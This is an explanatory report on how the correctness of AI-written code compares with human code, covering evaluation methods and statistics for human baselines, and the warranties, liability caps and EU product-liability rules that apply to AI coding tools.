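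A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused a problem. The share of pull requests that were reverts did not rise, so developers at this company doubled their output without a sudden collapse in quality. This is encouraging because the study measures real work over many months.

The share of pull requests that are reverts can stay flat or fall while the number of reverts grows. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4 and all pull requests by a factor of 1.8. At those rates, a team that started with 1,000 pull requests, 20 of them reverts, would end up with 1,800 pull requests and 28 reverts. The share falls from 2% to 1.6%, but customers may have encountered eight more faults.

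Many faults never lead to a revert:

- Somebody has to notice the fault. A silent failure, such as a discount that is slightly too small, can go unnoticed for months.
- Developers often repair a fault with a new change and leave the old one in place. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times at this company, faster than pull requests as a whole. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones.
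- Undoing a change becomes harder once other code depends on it.
- Poor structure makes later work slower without causing any single failure that would justify a revert.

The study may also have ended before many of the faults in this company's AI-authored code appeared, since much of that code was only a few months old. The defects that Patel, Liao and colleagues collected went unrepaired for a median of 88 days.

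The researchers also looked at later bug fixes. In the two weeks after a developer's AI-authored change, the same developer was no more likely to open a bug fix in that project than a new feature. But a colleague might have fixed any bug the change introduced, and the data didn't show whether a bug fix concerned the same file as the AI-authored change.

Review also changed during the study. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because fewer people looked closely at the code, more faults may have gone unnoticed before and after merging. He and colleagues caution that counting reverts does not capture defects, service incidents or maintenance problems.

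The study compares the same developers before and after they used AI, so it can't show how the AI's code would have fared without a developer to direct the work and discard bad attempts.

### Skilled people on the same tasks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is METR's latest comparison of AI models with skilled people. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the people tested. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached a time horizon of up to 27 hours. A model with a 27-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person that long. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour.

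This is the strongest evidence in favour of AI, because people and recent models attempted the same tasks. How much it shows depends on who the people were. In an earlier METR study, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to resolve the same issues. Adding simple comments to ten Python files, for example, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. A model that matches a contractor may therefore still be far behind a maintainer, at least on work that depends on knowing the project.

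METR's way of measuring task length may overstate human performance. According to ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), METR's original method averages the times of people who succeeded and ignores failed attempts. Suppose five people each spend four hours on a task and one of them fails. That is five hours of work per success, but METR's method would record four. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the finding of rapid improvement does not depend on this choice.

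Results on checkable tasks can also overstate how useful the code is. In METR's study of maintainers, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was much shorter when maintainers judged the code than when it was graded automatically. Nobody has published a similar correction for the models of late 2026, and the 27-hour figure might need a large one.

The November comparison also included tasks without a clear right answer, and AI did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither task is ordinary programming, but designing an evaluation resembles writing a specification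 because both require deciding what counts as a good result.

### Which comparisons favour AI

The evidence favours AI most clearly over skilled people working on unfamiliar tasks whose results can be checked automatically. On such tasks, a company that needs a working result could reasonably expect a leading model of late 2026 to do at least as well as an outside contractor, and usually much faster. AI-written code that developers have already selected and edited is close in quality to human-written code. It triggers fewer warnings per line, but it has about as many serious ones and may need more follow-up work.

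Human code still does better than AI code when someone who knows the project judges it. In METR's study, maintainers accepted human patches much more often than AI patches that had passed the tests, though the newest model tested was from September 2025. Human code also did better in CodeRabbit's figures, but these are much weaker evidence because it is uncertain who wrote the code and CodeRabbit did not explain how it found issues. Human contest solutions outperformed GPT-4o's, but this is weak evidence about either ordinary programmers or current models.

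The largest gap in the evidence concerns ordinary programmers' first drafts. The human code in these studies came from skilled people, finished projects or collections of working solutions. A fair comparison would give a representative group of programmers and the models of late 2026 the same tasks under the same checks, and none of these studies did that. The studies also don't show whether AI's mistakes are more likely than people's to be silent, because they don't count crashes and silent failures separately for each group.

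Long-term evidence on merged code is also scarce and may become harder to collect. At the company He and colleagues studied, only about one in ten pull requests still lacked the AI label by April 2026, and some of those may also have contained AI-written code.

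## How to measure running and correctness separately

Suppose a company gives the same 200 programming tasks to an AI model and a group of programmers. Each side writes one program per task, and the company counts crashes and silent failures separately. The results below are invented, but the calculations would work the same way with real ones.

### Fix the tasks first

Before anyone writes code, the evaluators should settle each task's description, tests and time limit, and write down what counts as a correct result. This stops them from adjusting the rules after seeing the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, calls this preregistration and considers it best practice.

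The tests need checking too. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 572 code benchmarks. For 84.2% of them, the creators had not considered how much of the code their tests would cover. For the PROBE study, Nogueira and colleagues had an AI model propose extra test inputs and kept only those for which three independent reference programs gave the same output. In mutation testing, the finished tests caught about 89% of the mutants.

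Lu and colleagues used another check for FrontierCode. Each task's author wrote a deliberately wrong or incomplete program and tried to get the grader to accept it. They then wrote a valid program that differed from the reference solution, to see whether the grader wrongly rejected it.

### Rules for a human baseline

A human baseline is the result of a stated group of people on the same tasks, judged the same way. Published baselines often leave out details readers need. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that work with images and text. Forty-nine included a human baseline, but only one of those gave a time limit for the participants.

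These rules would make the company's comparison fair:

- Both sides get the same descriptions, files and documentation. If the programmers may ask what a requirement means, the model may ask as well.
- Both sides have the same tools, such as a compiler, the visible tests and internet access. The evaluators also state whether the programmers may use AI, because a programmer with a coding agent is a different baseline from one without.
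- Both sides submit the same number of programs per task. They may run and revise their code before submitting it, but nobody uses the hidden tests to pick the best of five AI programs and compares it with a single human one.
- A task that someone gives up on counts as a failure. Leaving it out would make that side look better.
- The evaluators state how many people took part, how they recruited them, and how well the people knew the language and the project. A result for students or outside contractors doesn't apply to a project's own maintainers.
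- Reviewers don't know who wrote each program. Comments such as "generated by" have to go, and automatic formatting can remove some differences in style.

Giving people and models equal time is harder, because a model may finish in two minutes what takes a person three hours. Giving people a generous limit and reporting time and cost separately is more informative than setting the same limit for both.

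The international network's guidance advises evaluators to tune prompts on tasks other than the ones they report. The programmers could likewise do a few practice tasks to get used to the system.

When conditions can't be equal, evaluators should describe the differences. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires evaluators to report these differences, the number of participants and the testing conditions. Under the standard, evaluators who have no human baseline should explain why and provide another reference point. These requirements would also suit evaluations of code.

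METR's study of maintainers shows how to organise a blind review. The maintainers received the patches in waves, and where a project had two maintainers, METR divided the patches between them at random. Without random assignment, the stricter reviewer might get more of the AI patches or more of the human ones. METR cautions against using its results to compare people and AI directly, because the two didn't work under equal conditions.

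### Give each program one outcome

After collecting the programs, the evaluators run every test on each one, then go down this list and stop at the first outcome that applies.

| Outcome | When it applies | AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | The submission contains no program | 0 | 4 |
| Does not compile | The compiler rejects the program | 2 | 3 |
| Runtime error | At least one test ends in an error that the specification doesn't require | 5 | 9 |
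| Timeout | At least one test exceeds the time limit | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong result | Every test ends normally, but at least one result is wrong | 40 | 30 |
| Passes | Every test gives the right result | 150 | 150 |
| Total | | 200 | 200 |

The last two outcomes cover the programs that run, 190 for the AI and 180 for the people.

The order matters because a program can fail in several ways. If it crashes on one test and returns a wrong number on another, it counts as a runtime error here. This keeps the meaning of "runs" simple but hides some wrong results, so evaluators should also note how many crashing programs gave a wrong result on another test. PROBE splits each program's outcome across its tests, which gives more detail about partly working programs but doesn't show how many programs pass every test.

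### Audit the passes

To estimate how many passes are false, the evaluators draw a random sample of them from each side. Reviewers compare each sampled program with the specification and test it on new inputs. In the example, they audit 50 of the 150 passes on each side and find that 5 AI programs and 2 human-written programs are wrong.

The estimated share of correct programs is

(passes ÷ tasks) × (correct programs in the audit ÷ programs audited).

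For the AI, this is 150/200 × 45/50, or 67.5%. For the people, it is 150/200 × 48/50, or 72%.

Silent failures include the wrong results the tests caught and an estimate of those they missed. If 10% of the AI's 150 passes are wrong, that adds 15 to the 40 known cases, for a total of 55. If 4% of the people's 150 passes are wrong, that adds 6 to the 30 known cases, or 36 in all.

| Share of the 200 tasks | AI | People |
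|---|---|---|
| Runs | 95% | 90% |
| Passes | 75% | 75% |
| Correct (estimate) | 67.5% | 72% |
| Silent failures (estimate) | 27.5% | 18% |

The AI's code crashes less often and scores the same on tests, but its estimated correctness is lower. A company would choose the AI if it counted only crashes, and would see no difference if it looked only at test scores.

The estimates depend on choosing the audited programs at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows how little can be concluded from a partial audit when they aren't. The reviewers have confirmed that 45 of the AI's passes are correct and 5 are wrong, but nobody has checked the other 100. Without random selection, the number of correct programs could be anywhere from 45 to 145. If the reviewers picked the programs that looked most suspicious, the estimate would probably be too low.

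Evaluators can still examine suspicious programs more closely. They can divide the passing programs into groups, such as those with strong and weak tests, sample at random within each group, and weight each group's results by its size.

Reviewers make mistakes too, so at least two should judge each program independently. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, its engineers had to form their own opinion of a task before they saw the automated analysis, which could have influenced them.

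Auditing only the passes can lower a score but never raise it, so evaluators should also check some failures. METR's maintainers did this for patches to 27 issues and found only one issue where the grader had rejected a valid patch. With such a small sample, the true rate could be from about 1% to 18%. If 10% of the wrong results in the example were false rejections, the AI would gain 4 correct programs and the people 3, which would hardly change the comparison.

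### Why an AI judge needs its own audit

Having an AI model audit the programs would be cheaper, but its mistakes may differ between the two sides. Suppose an AI judge accepts 95% of correct programs from either side. It also accepts 80% of the AI's wrong programs, perhaps because they look tidy, but only 20% of the people's. If 90% of the AI's passes and 96% of the people's are correct, the judge accepts

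- 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 80% = 93.5% of the AI's passes
- 0.96 × 95% + 0.04 × 20% = 92.0% of the people's passes.

The AI now appears to be ahead. Correcting both results with the same average error rates wouldn't fix this, because the two results have different error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data from two models answering biology questions. Applying the same correction to both models ranked the wrong one higher with high confidence.

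Human reviewers therefore need to check the judge separately on AI and human programs, which uses up much of the saving. Choi and colleagues tested 56 judge-model pairs on text questions, and the judge would have reduced the number of human checks needed in only 6 of them. Both studies used exam questions, so the figures for code may differ.

### How certain the difference is

The audits found 7 wrong programs, 5 from the AI and 2 from the people. If passing programs from the AI and the people were equally likely to be wrong, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 44% of the time.

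A confidence interval shows how large the difference could be. If a share p of the n audited programs is wrong, and the audit draws from M passes, the standard error of p is

√[(1 − n/M) × p(1 − p)/(n − 1)].

The factor 1 − n/M reduces the standard error as the audit covers more of the passes. With p = 0.10, n = 50 and M = 150, the standard error for the AI is 3.5 percentage points. Multiplying this by the 75% of its programs that passed gives a standard error of 2.6 points for its share of correct programs. The same calculation gives 1.7 points for the people. The standard error of the difference is √(2.6² + 1.7²), or about 3.1 points.

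The people therefore lead by 4.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 10.6. The interval includes zero, so the audits don't establish that the people wrote more correct programs, even on these 200 tasks.

The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because this kind of interval is often too narrow for small samples (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*). In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian methods, which start with a range of possible rates and update it with the data. If every rate is equally likely at the start, the chance that the AI's passes contain more errors than the people's is about 87%. That is some evidence in the people's favour, but there is still roughly a one-in-eight chance that the people's passes contain more errors.

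A larger audit would narrow the interval. If the reviewers checked 100 passes on each side and found 10 and 4 wrong, the interval would be 1.4 to 7.6 points. Checking all 150 would remove the sampling error for these tasks.

### From these tasks to other tasks

The company probably cares more about its future work than about these 200 tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population is more uncertain because a different set of tasks might have favoured the other side. If we treat the two sides as separate samples, the interval for the people's lead widens to about −6 to 15 points. A complete audit would narrow it only to about −4 to 13 points.

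Comparing the sides task by task can reduce this uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends these paired comparisons because both sides usually find the same tasks hard. The AI's 5-point lead on running, for example, comes from its programs failing to run on 10 tasks and the people's on 20, but these totals don't show how many tasks both sides failed.

| Both failed to run | Only the AI failed | Only the people failed | 95% interval for the AI's lead |
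|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tasks | 10 | 20 | −0.3 to 10.3 points |
| 5 tasks | 5 | 15 | 0.7 to 9.3 points |
| 10 tasks | 0 | 10 | 2.0 to 8.0 points |

The totals alone don't show whether the lead is clear or uncertain, so the evaluators should publish the outcome of each task. The tie on tests is uncertain too. If each side passed 30 tasks that the other failed, the true difference on similar tasks could be nearly 8 points in either direction.

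Miller also recommends calculating in advance how many tasks an evaluation needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 4.5 points, the company would need about 1,600 fully audited tasks if it compared the sides separately. With paired results and a correlation of 0.5 between the two sides, it would need about 800.

The precision of a human baseline depends on the number of programmers as well as the number of tasks. If ten programmers each do 20 tasks, one careless programmer could spoil several results, so the 200 results aren't independent. If two results from the same programmer have a correlation of 0.1, the baseline's variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, and the 200 results are only as informative as about 69 independent ones. Forty programmers doing five tasks each would give a more precise baseline.

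An AI model's results also vary from run to run. According to Baltes and colleagues, 64% of the benchmarks in the survey reported a single run without controlling for this variation. The company could run the model several times and average the results for each task, but five runs of 200 tasks don't count as 1,000 independent tasks.

### When a silent failure should count for more than a crash

A silent failure often costs more than a crash because it lasts longer. Suppose a crash in a shop's checkout loses $500 in sales before someone notices and fixes it a day later. A discount error that loses $50 a day but goes unnoticed for 60 days costs $3,000. Wrong results can also spread into invoices, stock orders and tax records, which somebody then has to correct.

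In other cases a silent failure deserves the same weight as a crash, or less. A medical pump that stops may do more harm than one that shows the wrong time on its screen. A silent failure may do little harm if someone checks every result before using it. A company whose tests are already as good as the evaluators' would catch the 40 wrong AI results and the 30 wrong human ones before release, so only the false passes, an estimated 15 from AI and 6 from humans, would reach its customers.

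In the example, whether the AI or the people do better depends on how much weight silent failures get. Suppose a program that doesn't run gets a penalty of 1 and a silent failure gets a penalty of w. The AI's total penalty is 10 + 55w, and the people's is 20 + 36w. The AI does better only if w is below 10/19, or about half the penalty for a program that doesn't run.

These totals include the difference between the audits, which is uncertain. If 7% of the passes on both sides were wrong, the AI would have 50.5 silent failures and the people 40.5. They would then tie at w = 1, and the people would do better at any higher weight. Each side failed the tests on 50 tasks, but more of the people's failures were visible without the tests.

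FrontierCode gives a score of zero for failing any blocker, whether the code crashes or produces a wrong result. That is reasonable for deciding whether to merge a change, but it doesn't let readers weigh crashes and wrong results differently. If evaluators publish all six outcome counts and the audit results, a hospital and a photo-sharing site can each work out which side's failures would do them less harm.

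## What sellers of coding tools promise and what the law adds

The standard contracts for the main AI coding tools contain no promise that the code will be correct, or even that it will run. GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, is the most direct. In its terms for individual users, in force since April 2026, it warns that output "may be inaccurate, incomplete, or non-functional" and gives no guarantee against errors or security flaws.

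The table compares these terms with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, an older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, and Anysphere's *Terms of Service* for the code editor Cursor.

| Seller | Promise about the output | Who has to check it | Limit on what the seller pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (individuals) | None | The user, by "reviewing, testing, and validating" it | Nothing for lost profits, lost data or indirect losses |
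| Anthropic (businesses) | None | The customer, with human review "where appropriate" in substance | 12 months' fees, and nothing for lost profits or revenue |
| OpenAI (businesses) | None about accuracy | The customer, who is "solely responsible" | 12 months' fees in most cases, and nothing for lost profits |
| Cursor | None | The user, who bears "all risks" | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more, and nothing for lost profits |

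Cursor changed its name to Grok Build on 30 November 2026, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). SpaceXSI has owned it since August, according to *Cursor wird Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026). The terms in the table date from before the name change.

OpenAI came closest to promising quality when it warranted, in the older version of its terms, that its services would "conform in all material respects with the documentation". A customer could rely on this if a documented feature were missing. But if the documentation describes a tool that suggests code, a wrong suggestion doesn't breach the promise. OpenAI's terms of May 2026, quoted by the contract archive ConductAtlas (2026), don't guarantee that content will be accurate or that OpenAI will correct defects.

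Google similarly warns, in older terms for its Workspace office software, that its AI services "may provide inaccurate or offensive Generated Output" (quoted in Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*).

Users are still responsible for checking code when an agent runs it by itself. Cursor users who switch on automatic execution accept the risk of outages, software defects, data loss and security flaws, and must arrange their own safeguards and tests. Cursor added its general warning about errors in June 2025, as Schneider (2025) describes in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*.

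Limits on liability can restrict what a customer recovers even when the customer can show that the seller broke the contract. Suppose a shop pays $40 a month for a coding tool and loses $3,000 in revenue through a faulty discount. A cap of 12 months' fees would limit recovery to $480, and a cap of six months' fees would limit it to $240. The shop might not get even that, because these contracts exclude lost profits and the seller never promised a correct discount.

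The contract can depend on the subscription as well as the tool. Anthropic applies its individual terms to people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, through a Free, Pro or Max plan, and its commercial terms to business services. GitHub has separate agreements for businesses. According to its *Customer Terms*, the Generative AI Services Terms replaced the Copilot terms for new business customers in March 2026. A company whose employees use personal subscriptions may therefore lack protections it assumes it has.

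### Promises about availability and copyright

Some sellers promise that a service will be available. GitHub has a service level agreement for Enterprise Cloud, its hosting service for large organisations. Such agreements usually set the minimum percentage of time the service must be available and give customers a credit if it falls short. At 99.9%, a service could be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The promise covers only whether the service responds, so a tool could meet it even if all the code it returned were wrong.

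Sellers also offer indemnities against intellectual property claims, meaning they agree to cover certain losses customers suffer from those claims. If a programmer sues a customer because AI-written code copies the programmer's work, the seller may defend the customer and pay the damages.

Anthropic offers this cover to commercial customers for paid use, and its liability cap doesn't apply to the cover. However, the cover excludes claims to the extent they arise from the customer's changes to the code, from combining the code with other technology, or from using a patented invention in the code. Programmers routinely edit AI-written code and combine it with their own, so the cause of a claim could be hard to establish.

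GitHub says its Copilot indemnity applies only if the customer turns on a filter that detects suggestions matching existing code. Google Cloud covers intellectual property claims about its models' output and training data. Its April 2026 list of covered services included Gemini for Google Cloud (Google Cloud, 2026). Early versions of products often have less protection. OpenAI's *Service Terms*, for example, exclude beta services from its indemnities.

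GitHub's older business terms for Copilot show that these indemnities have little to do with bugs. The terms extended any defence against third-party claims to Copilot's suggestions, according to ConductAtlas' *Third Party Claims Defense Applies to Copilot* (2026). ConductAtlas also quotes the terms as leaving customers with "all responsibility" for their code, including the suggestions they used. A customer might have been covered if a suggestion copied someone's code, but bore the loss if it miscalculated a discount.

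Indemnities can also protect the seller. Individual GitHub users agree to cover GitHub's losses from claims about AI output that they put into their products.

### Whether the disclaimers hold in the United States

US law mostly lets sellers exclude promises about quality. Nearly all states have adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on the sale of goods. Under Article 2, a merchant implicitly promises that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, but can exclude this promise with conspicuous wording or by selling the goods "as is". This is one reason software contracts often print their disclaimers in capitals. Courts have often applied Article 2 to software, but its application to online software is less certain because it covers goods.

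The disclaimers have limits. A specific factual claim, such as "every program compiles", can create an express warranty, which is harder to exclude than an implied one, though vague praise such as "build better software faster" usually doesn't. Some states restrict disclaimers in consumer sales, and courts can refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms. Under Article 2, a clause that excludes damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumed unfair, but one that excludes a business's commercial losses is not.

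### The EU Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, a contract can't rule out every legal claim. Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It expressly treats software as a product, whether the software comes on a device or runs online, and it counts AI developers as manufacturers. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, but a substantial update after that date can bring existing software under the new ones.

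A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the manufacturer presents the product, its foreseeable uses, its effects on connected products, and safety requirements such as cybersecurity. A warning can affect what people are entitled to expect, but listing everything that might go wrong doesn't make a dangerous product safe.

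An ordinary bug therefore isn't necessarily a legal defect. A photo app that crashes whenever someone opens its settings violates its specification but probably endangers nobody. An insulin pump that never crashes but calculates a dangerous dose is defective. The legal test depends on safety, not on whether the software fails with a runtime error or silently.

Only people, not companies, can claim for their own harm, though an insurer that has paid a victim may take over the claim. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for work, and to data used even partly for work. Financial loss isn't enough for a claim without one of the covered kinds of damage.

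| What happens | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| A shop's website shows a wrong average rating | No claim, because nobody suffers a covered kind of damage |
| A faulty discount costs a shop $3,000 | No claim, because the loss is purely financial |
| A heating controller overheats and burns a family's furniture | A claim, if the controller was unsafe and caused the fire |
| An app silently corrupts a family's only copies of its photos | A possible claim for private data |
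| The same app corrupts a photographer's work for clients | No claim, because the data are professional |

If the family could restore its photos from a backup at no cost, it might have no loss to claim.

When the directive doesn't help, an EU consumer whose paid app is faulty but safe may still be entitled to a repair, a price reduction or a refund under the rules on digital content. A business usually has to rely on its contract.

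The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, so a visible failure may be easier to prove than a silent one. The court can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules could help a person who has no access to the program's code.

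EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. Some countries may miss the deadline. In those countries, a person generally couldn't sue a private company directly under the directive, but courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. A company that sells software across the EU therefore needs to check each country's law.

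### Toolmaker, software company and open-source developer

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to write the software for its heating controller, and a bug causes a fire in a family's home. The family can claim from the company because it is the controller's manufacturer, regardless of who or what wrote the code. The company can't exclude this liability in its contract with the family.

The company could try to recover the money from the toolmaker, but their contract may limit it to a few hundred dollars or nothing. It could not easily defend itself by arguing that its own staff had missed the bug, because the directive excuses undiscovered defects only if nobody could have discovered them with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

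It is less clear whether the family could also claim from the toolmaker. The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, and the injured person can then claim the full amount from either. But the directive's introductory text excludes mere source code, treating it as information rather than a product. A toolmaker could argue that it supplied only text, which the heating company turned into a product. The family might answer that the coding tool itself was defective. Courts have not yet settled how the new rules apply to this case.

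The toolmaker's position would be weaker if its AI model ran inside the controller and chose the temperature, because the model would then be much more like a component. The toolmaker could also face a direct claim if its agent destroyed private photos on someone's home computer. If the tool was defective, a $100 cap in the contract wouldn't limit a claim under the directive, although the user's own carelessness could reduce the compensation.

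Open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. If a volunteer publishes a free library and the heating company builds it into the controller, the company can be liable for a defect in the library, but the volunteer can't. The exemption may not apply if the developer charges for the software or requires personal data in return, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

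A heating company that buys a component from a small software business can agree not to recover compensation from that business. The agreement does not affect the injured family's rights.

### Why a guarantee doesn't show that code is right

A legal guarantee determines who pays for an error, but it doesn't change the code. A compiler or a proof, by contrast, can rule out some errors before anyone runs the program.

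Suppose 4% of the changes that an AI tool writes are faulty, and each faulty change costs the customer $500 on average. A seller that promised to cover these losses would expect to pay $20 per change. It could add $20 to the price of each change and leave the tool as it was. The customer would then have a strong guarantee, but 4% of the changes would still be faulty. A rival tool with no guarantee and a fault rate of 2% would cost the customer an average of $10 per change in losses. The customer would do better on average with the rival, unless it charged at least $10 more per change than the first tool's price before the $20 increase.

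A guarantee can still improve the code over time, because a seller that pays for faults has a reason to prevent them. But the seller pays only for faults that customers notice and can prove. If customers claimed for one fault in four, the guarantee would cost the seller $5 per change instead of $20, so code sold with a cheap guarantee could still have many silent failures.

The lack of a guarantee is equally weak evidence that code is bad. Human programmers have long published excellent open-source software under licences that disclaim all warranties. A toolmaker also has reason to disclaim them even when its tool writes good code, because it has little control over how customers use the output, and the same wrong number could spoil a hobby project or shut down a factory.
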